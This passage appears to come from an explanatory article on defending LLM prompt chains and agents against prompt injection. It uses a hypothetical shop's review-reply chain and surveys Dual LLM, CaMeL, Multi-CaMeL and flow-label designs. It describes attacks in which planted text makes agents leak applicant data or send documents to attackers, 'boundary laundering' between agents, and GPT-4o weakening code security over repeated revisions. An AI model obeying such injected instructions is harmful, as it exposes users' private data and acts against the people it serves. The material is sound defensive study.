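In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with 10 pieces of C and Java code in which neither analysis tools nor experts had found a security flaw. They had GPT-4o revise each piece 10 times, feeding each version into the next call, and did this with each of four kinds of prompt. No person intervened between rounds. The researchers checked the resulting 400 versions with analysis tools and by hand.

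The number of critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. As the original code had no known flaws, that figure must compare the fifth round with an earlier revision. Counting flaws of every severity, the average per version was 2.1 in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three. The kind of improvement requested made a large difference:

| What the prompt requested | Flaws found | Critical flaws |
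|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster or leaner code | 124 | 37 |
| "Better" code | 67 | 14 |
| More secure code | 38 | 7 |

Even the revisions prompted for security added flaws. About 27% of them made the code safer overall, mostly in the first three rounds, but later rounds tended to add subtler mistakes, such as misused encryption functions. In another case, GPT-4o was prompted only to improve the code, and by the second round it had simplified a database query by removing its parameters, which are the standard protection against SQL injection.

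The study used only 10 starting samples and one model, which is now old, and programmers usually look at the code between revisions. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review between rounds and no more than three rounds without it. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found the same problem in a separate experiment with 96 chains of revisions, also on GPT-4o. Even when the prompt explicitly asked the model to strengthen security, security got worse in 28.6% of cases. According to the paper, a security requirement in a prompt competes with other aims, such as speed, so the model can gradually drift away from it.

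The shop revises a short text only once, so these rates don't apply to it, but the competition between aims does. If a draft warns a customer not to use a kettle with a loose lid, a call that has to get the reply under 60 words may cut the warning as readily as it cuts BANANA. A prompt that only detects problems can't cause this damage because it returns a verdict without changing the reply. If the developer asks the same call to fix whatever it finds, the shop will publish new text that nothing has checked.

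## Designs that stay safe when the prompts are known

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The same assumption makes sense for prompt chains because many applications leak their prompts. The shop's developer would design the application as if the website displayed p1 and p2 next to the reviews.

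A secret prompt is a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. A key is random, and its owner can replace it without changing how the system works, whereas the second prompt describes a job, and every published reply reveals part of that description. The closest equivalent to a key in a prompt is a random code that the software generates for each run, like the ID codes that stopped forged web page elements in the experiments by Choi and colleagues.

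After recovering parts of Notion's prompts, swyx wrote in Latent Space that prompts are like client-side JavaScript, the code that a website sends to each visitor's browser. Anyone can read that code, so careful web developers keep passwords out of it and check on the server who may open an account.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security flaws, likewise advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A customer who reads the prompt learns little of use if the bank's ordinary software enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, an attacker might lift the limit with an injection without ever seeing the wording. OWASP therefore recommends enforcing such controls outside the model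 in a deterministic, auditable way.

Keeping prompts secret can still have commercial value, because a competitor who copies a good prompt avoids the work of developing it. F5's *LLM07*, a training page from a network security company, compares a leaked system prompt to the leaked source code of a proprietary application. Secrecy also delays attackers somewhat. A developer can keep the prompts private for these reasons and still build an application that would be safe if they leaked.

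### Narrowing the handover

The developer of a plain chain can limit how much the draft is able to carry from the review to the second call. A message's capacity depends on how many different messages the sender could have chosen:

capacity in bits = log2(number of possible messages)

If the first call may return only one of eight categories, the capacity is log2(8), or 3 bits. If it may return any 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^200 possible messages, and the capacity is 200 × log2(100,000), or about 3,300 bits. Here are some other limits for comparison:

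| What the first call may return | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of 8 categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| Two whole numbers from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| 100 keyboard characters | 95^100 | About 660 bits |
| 200 tokens | 100,000^200 | About 3,300 bits |

These are upper limits. A readable draft of 200 tokens carries far less than 3,300 bits because English is predictable, but it still has plenty of room for BANANA, a link or an instruction to the next call. An attacker who fully controls a choice among eight categories can only pick one of them.

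The limit holds only if ordinary code enforces it. The code should check every value against the permitted list and reject any field that isn't in the schema, which would have stopped the extra field in the Workout Planner. It also needs a rule for bad output. *L3M* (2026), which presents software for running agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports anyone can submit. A separate model checks whether each report describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". A report that hijacks this model can only change which of the three words gets through.

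*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and the agent that takes actions can receive from it only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The paper applies the method to three agents: one that shops, one that schedules meetings and one that fixes software bugs.

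The shopping agent is the most similar to the kettle shop because it has to learn from reviews written by strangers. The quarantined agent gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent that makes the purchase sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews. Using the median also limits the influence of any single review. Jacob and colleagues tested this on 500 shopping requests, with an instruction hidden in a review that was meant to stop the agent from buying the right product. They report that attack success fell to zero in all three applications.

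They argue that a number can't contain an instruction, but a number with no upper limit can encode any text. For example, BANANA becomes 020114011401 when each letter is written as its place in the alphabet. The next model would have to decode the number before acting on the text, which is unlikely unless something prompts it to. Limiting the number to a range of 0 to 10 rules this out. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent this kind of decoding. They also exclude misleading content from the threat they address, so a dishonest review can still receive two scores of 10.

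A looser approach allows free text but keeps it short. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) pairs an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted text, with a Safe Agent, which acts. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test. The reasoning is that attacks on the strongest models now tend to need long injections, while a useful hint can be short. A detector also checks each hint.

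An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the software bugs and carried out 97.0% of the planted instructions. The Twin Agent, using the same model, fixed 62.5% and carried out none. A version that let no information through was just as safe but fixed no bugs, because the agent making the repairs never learned what was wrong.

Hu and colleagues then attacked Twin Agent with knowledge of its design. They optimised hints to persuade the Safe Agent and planted an instruction telling the Explore Agent to copy them out, which it did every time. Over whole tasks, 11 of 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. None of the 11 worked again in five further tries each, so they may have succeeded by chance, but an attacker with many targets can keep trying until that happens. Limiting the length of each hint also doesn't limit the total, since an agent that takes 50 steps could receive 5,000 characters.

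A character limit would do little to protect the shop. It makes the second call harder to manipulate, but BANANA is only six letters long and could still get through. If the attacker wants to put a word on a public page, the developer has to restrict which words are allowed, and limiting length is a poor way to do that.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Many applications can't reduce their input to a few categories. An assistant that summarises email has to produce a summary. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to handle such text without letting it influence the model that acts. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits the controller, which is ordinary software. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

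1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the latest email, under the name $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the actual email into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and informs the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
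5. The privileged model writes a line for the user that includes the name $VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays the result.

The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction in either can't make it delete the user's messages. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check the choice and pass it to the privileged model.

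In a warning about chains in the same post, Willison advises treating anything the quarantined model outputs as "potentially radioactive", even after it has been through further calls. In the shop's chain, this would apply to both the draft and the edited reply.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", because it makes software complicated and one mistake in the controller could undo the protection. An attacker could also trick the user into copying text from a summary and pasting it into the attacker's website.

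### Six patterns and what they leave open

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out a rule for such designs. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow the rule to different degrees:

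| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | The content of those actions, such as an email's wording |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for the attacker's own document |
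| Dual LLM | The model that acts handles untrusted text by name only | The text behind the names |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | The values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before a later call | Anything that an earlier output carried over |

One of their ten case studies is a tool that summarises product reviews. If the tool reads all the reviews in one prompt, a single malicious review can corrupt the whole summary. In the map-reduce version, a separate call reads each review and marks it against categories such as "good price" and "easy to use", and the software adds up the results. A malicious review can still get itself marked positively in every category, but an ordinary glowing review could do the same.

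The shop already uses a weak form of context minimisation, because the second call receives the draft without the review. A case study on a medical chatbot shows why that isn't enough. Removing the patient's message from a later call still leaves the model's summary of the symptoms, which can contain an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer two stronger versions. One also removes the summary, so the answer can't respond to what the patient wrote. The other restricts the summary to a fixed structure with no free text, which keeps most of the chatbot's usefulness if the symptoms fit the structure.

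Brodt and colleagues note that attackers can use delayed invocation, the technique in the Google Assistant attack, to get around a plan fixed in advance. This works because the planted instruction takes effect in a later request that has its own plan.

### CaMeL

In the Dual LLM pattern, an attacker can't choose the action but may be able to choose its details. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model reads some meeting notes to find Bob's address. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out the planned action but sends the document to the attacker.

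DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its planner, a privileged model, sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to remind Bob of a meeting, the program might be:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="We meet tomorrow.")
```

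A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags the variable holding it with its source and who may read it. When the quarantined model extracts an address, the interpreter gives the address the same tags because it came from the email. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a security policy written in ordinary code. The policy might allow email to known contacts and require the user's approval for anyone else. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, states that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable.

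This gives a firmer guarantee than a detector, because no wording in the email can add a line to the program, but the agent completes fewer tasks. In the *Twin Agent* tests on AgentDojo, an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9% of tasks, and 41.5% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of tasks. That figure is low partly because Hu and colleagues cut the planner's retry limit from ten to three to save money. They give the original result as about 35%.

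Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence to offer strong guarantees without adding more AI. He was nervous about its policies, though, because somebody has to write and maintain them, and users asked to approve too many actions start approving everything.

### When each stage is safe but the chain is not

CaMeL protects one agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a system isn't safe just because every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built a system with three agents running GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

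The database agent fetched the records and the orchestrator had them summarised, without either planner seeing them. But the orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a two-step program to message Julie and email the attacker.

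Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is trust inheritance in which text that one agent treats as data becomes part of the next agent's instructions. The shop's line `Reply: {draft}` does the same thing on a small scale. The researchers also prove that in any system with more than one agent, a tool that returns untrusted data, and agents flexible enough to pass results on, there is some user request that lets the data influence a later agent's plan.

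Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. One part holds the instruction, which the next planner reads. The other holds named variables, which the planner can use but not read. The interpreter blocks a call if the instruction part depends on any tool's output.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks for each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

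| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages in the middle column correspond to nine successful attacks out of 4,745, and all nine used boundary laundering. These attacks weren't written to exploit that flaw, so an attacker who knew about it could probably succeed more often.

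On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures happened because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when the data is unexpected. In some tasks, one agent couldn't find records for the right dates and returned records for nearby dates, and the program continued with them.

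The benchmark's attacks are fixed, so Peters-Gill and colleagues warn developers using GPT-5.5 against concluding from the table that CaMeL has large drawbacks and prevents nothing. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own automated attacker consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. The main reason to use a structural defence is to stop attacks that nobody has written yet, and a benchmark can't measure those.

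CaMeL would also protect the shop less than these results suggest. The shop's program always drafts, edits and publishes, so an injection already can't add a step, and BANANA would still pass through as the value of a variable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that when an assistant emails a user's schedule to the boss, an instruction planted in the calendar can rewrite the whole email, though it can't change the recipient.

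### Tracking where text came from

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older idea from computer security. *SPA* (2026) explains that confidentiality labels record who may see a piece of information, and integrity labels record how far to trust it. FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps both labels for everything its planner has read and blocks any tool call that would break the rules for either.

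For a model call, the cautious rule is that the output is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy thing in the input:

trust(y1) = min(trust(p1), trust(x))

trust(y2) = min(trust(p2), trust(y1))

The shop's developer wrote both prompts, but a stranger wrote x, so y1 and y2 both get the stranger's label. This labeling rule suits chains because it ignores wording, so a paraphrase doesn't defeat it the way it can defeat a canary search. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses the rule to protect private records. Its checker receives the outgoing message along with every record that might have contributed to it, so it can catch a paraphrase or coded reference that a filter on the text alone would miss.

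The rule also marks all of the shop's replies as untrusted, including honest ones, so it can't help the shop choose which to publish. The rule would be more useful if the developer added customers' order histories to the first prompt. The draft would then carry a confidentiality label, and the software could refuse to publish anything derived from a private record, regardless of any instructions in the review.

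Labels can also miss influence that passes through a program's decisions. Suppose a program sets a variable called "urgent" to false and changes it to true only if a review mentions an injury. If the review mentions none, the program never changes the variable, and a simple tracker still labels it as trusted, even though the review determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for agents, criticises FIDES for ignoring this kind of flow. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some cases and that multi-CaMeL inherits the fault. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes that untrusted text can cause harm through its influence even when none of it appears in the result.

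Even with perfect tracking, if untrusted data determines which of two branches a program takes, an attacker can pick the branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the trusted plan contained both branches. A developer therefore has to be content with either outcome before letting untrusted data determine the branch.

Labels can limit tool use without banning it. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a subagent may use tools freely until it reads something untrusted, and the system then restricts its tool calls. Schwarz similarly recommends checks just before text changes a plan, triggers a tool or enters memory, because a wrong label does the most damage at those points.

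### Limiting the consequences

The remaining controls limit what an attack can do once it has succeeded. The oldest is least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Many agents don't follow it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents that run on users' own computers, found that every internal stage has the same access as the whole agent, so no internal boundary contains a fault. In the agents that *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* examines, a plug-in that needs one configuration file is allowed to read every file the agent can reach. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents can also, by default, call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may be in control.

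When tasks require different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with the least access it needs. In a chain, the developer can set access separately for each call. Neither of the shop's calls needs tools, customer records or access to the website. Only the publishing code needs access to the website, and its account should be able to add a reply under one review and do nothing else.

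Links and images need their own rule because either can carry private text to an attacker's server, as the image did in the Workout Planner attack. Willison advises allowing only addresses on an approved list. The shop can be stricter because its replies never need a link or an image. Its code can reject any reply that contains one and display all other replies as plain text. This would stop the fraudulent link, the worst outcome considered for the shop so far.

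Developers most often suggest human approval as the control, but its value depends on how much people have to approve. Willison expects users of an assistant to click "OK" as fast as possible, which defeats the purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that approval is fairly easy at a desk but much harder through a voice interface, and that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. A shop employee reading 60-word replies has a better chance of spotting a problem, since BANANA is plainly visible. But an employee who reads hundreds of good replies a day will stop paying attention, so it is better to send them only the doubtful ones.

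### The shop redesigned

The shop can combine these controls and still use two calls. The first call now fills in a form instead of writing a draft, ordinary code checks the form, and the second call writes the reply from it:

f = M(p_form, x)

f′ = check(f)

y2 = M(p_reply, f′)

The form has an overall verdict (positive, mixed or negative) and two lists, one of things the customer praised and one of things they complained about. Both lists draw on the same eight topics: speed, looks, lid, noise, price, delivery, safety and other. The review of the kettle becomes:

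```
{
  "verdict": "mixed",
  "praise": ["speed", "looks"],
  "complaints": ["lid", "delivery"]
}
```

The code rejects unknown fields and values. It also removes repeats and sorts the lists, because the order of eight items could carry another 15 bits. There are then 3 × 2^8 × 2^8 = 196,608 possible forms, a capacity of 17.6 bits. A form that fails the check goes to a member of staff, and so does any form that mentions safety or "other". For the rest, the code adds the product's name from the shop's own database, and the second call might return:

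> Thanks for your review. We're glad you like the kettle's speed and its looks. We're sorry about the lid and the delivery. Our support team will be happy to help.

Before publishing, the code checks the length and rejects links, images and hidden characters.

An attacker can know all of this, including both prompts and the list of topics. A review with the BANANA instruction might take complete control of the first call, but the form has no field for the word. If the first call outputs it anyway, the check fails and a person reads the review. The second call never receives the reviewer's words, so an attacker gains nothing by forging its delimiters. Including the review in the second call to ground its answer would remove this protection.

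The reply is worse than the original because a list of topics loses details such as the stiff lid. The developer could make replies more helpful by adding topics such as "late delivery", and each new yes-or-no item would add only one bit of capacity. But nobody can list every complaint in advance, so staff will handle the unusual ones, which most deserve a thoughtful reply.

The shop could restore some detail with a Dual LLM variable. The second call would write a sentence containing a placeholder such as $DETAIL, which the code would replace with the customer's own words in quotation marks. This protects the second call but not the public page, where BANANA could appear inside the quotation. Readers would at least see that the shop is quoting a customer, whose full review is already on the same page.

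An attacker can also still influence the chain within the limits of the form. A rival could post reviews complaining about the lid, and the shop would repeatedly apologise for a fault that doesn't exist. This requires no injection, and the original chain had the same weakness. Someone could also flood the staff with reviews that mention safety. The usual remedies for fake reviews apply, such as accepting reviews only from people who bought the product.

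The redesign works because a short public reply needs little information from the review, but some second prompts need much more. Suppose the shop also used a model to correct the spelling in customers' reviews before publishing them. That call has to read untrusted text and return nearly all of it. A schema with a single text field would accept any words, and a list of permitted words would ruin the reviews. An injection could make the call drop or soften a complaint, and the result would still look like an ordinary review.

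For a polishing call like this, the developer can remove the model's access to tools and private data, block links, and keep the original so anyone can compare the two versions. Code could also reject an edit that changes more than a few words, since correcting spelling rarely requires that. This would catch a missing paragraph, but not the loss of "not" from "do not buy this kettle".
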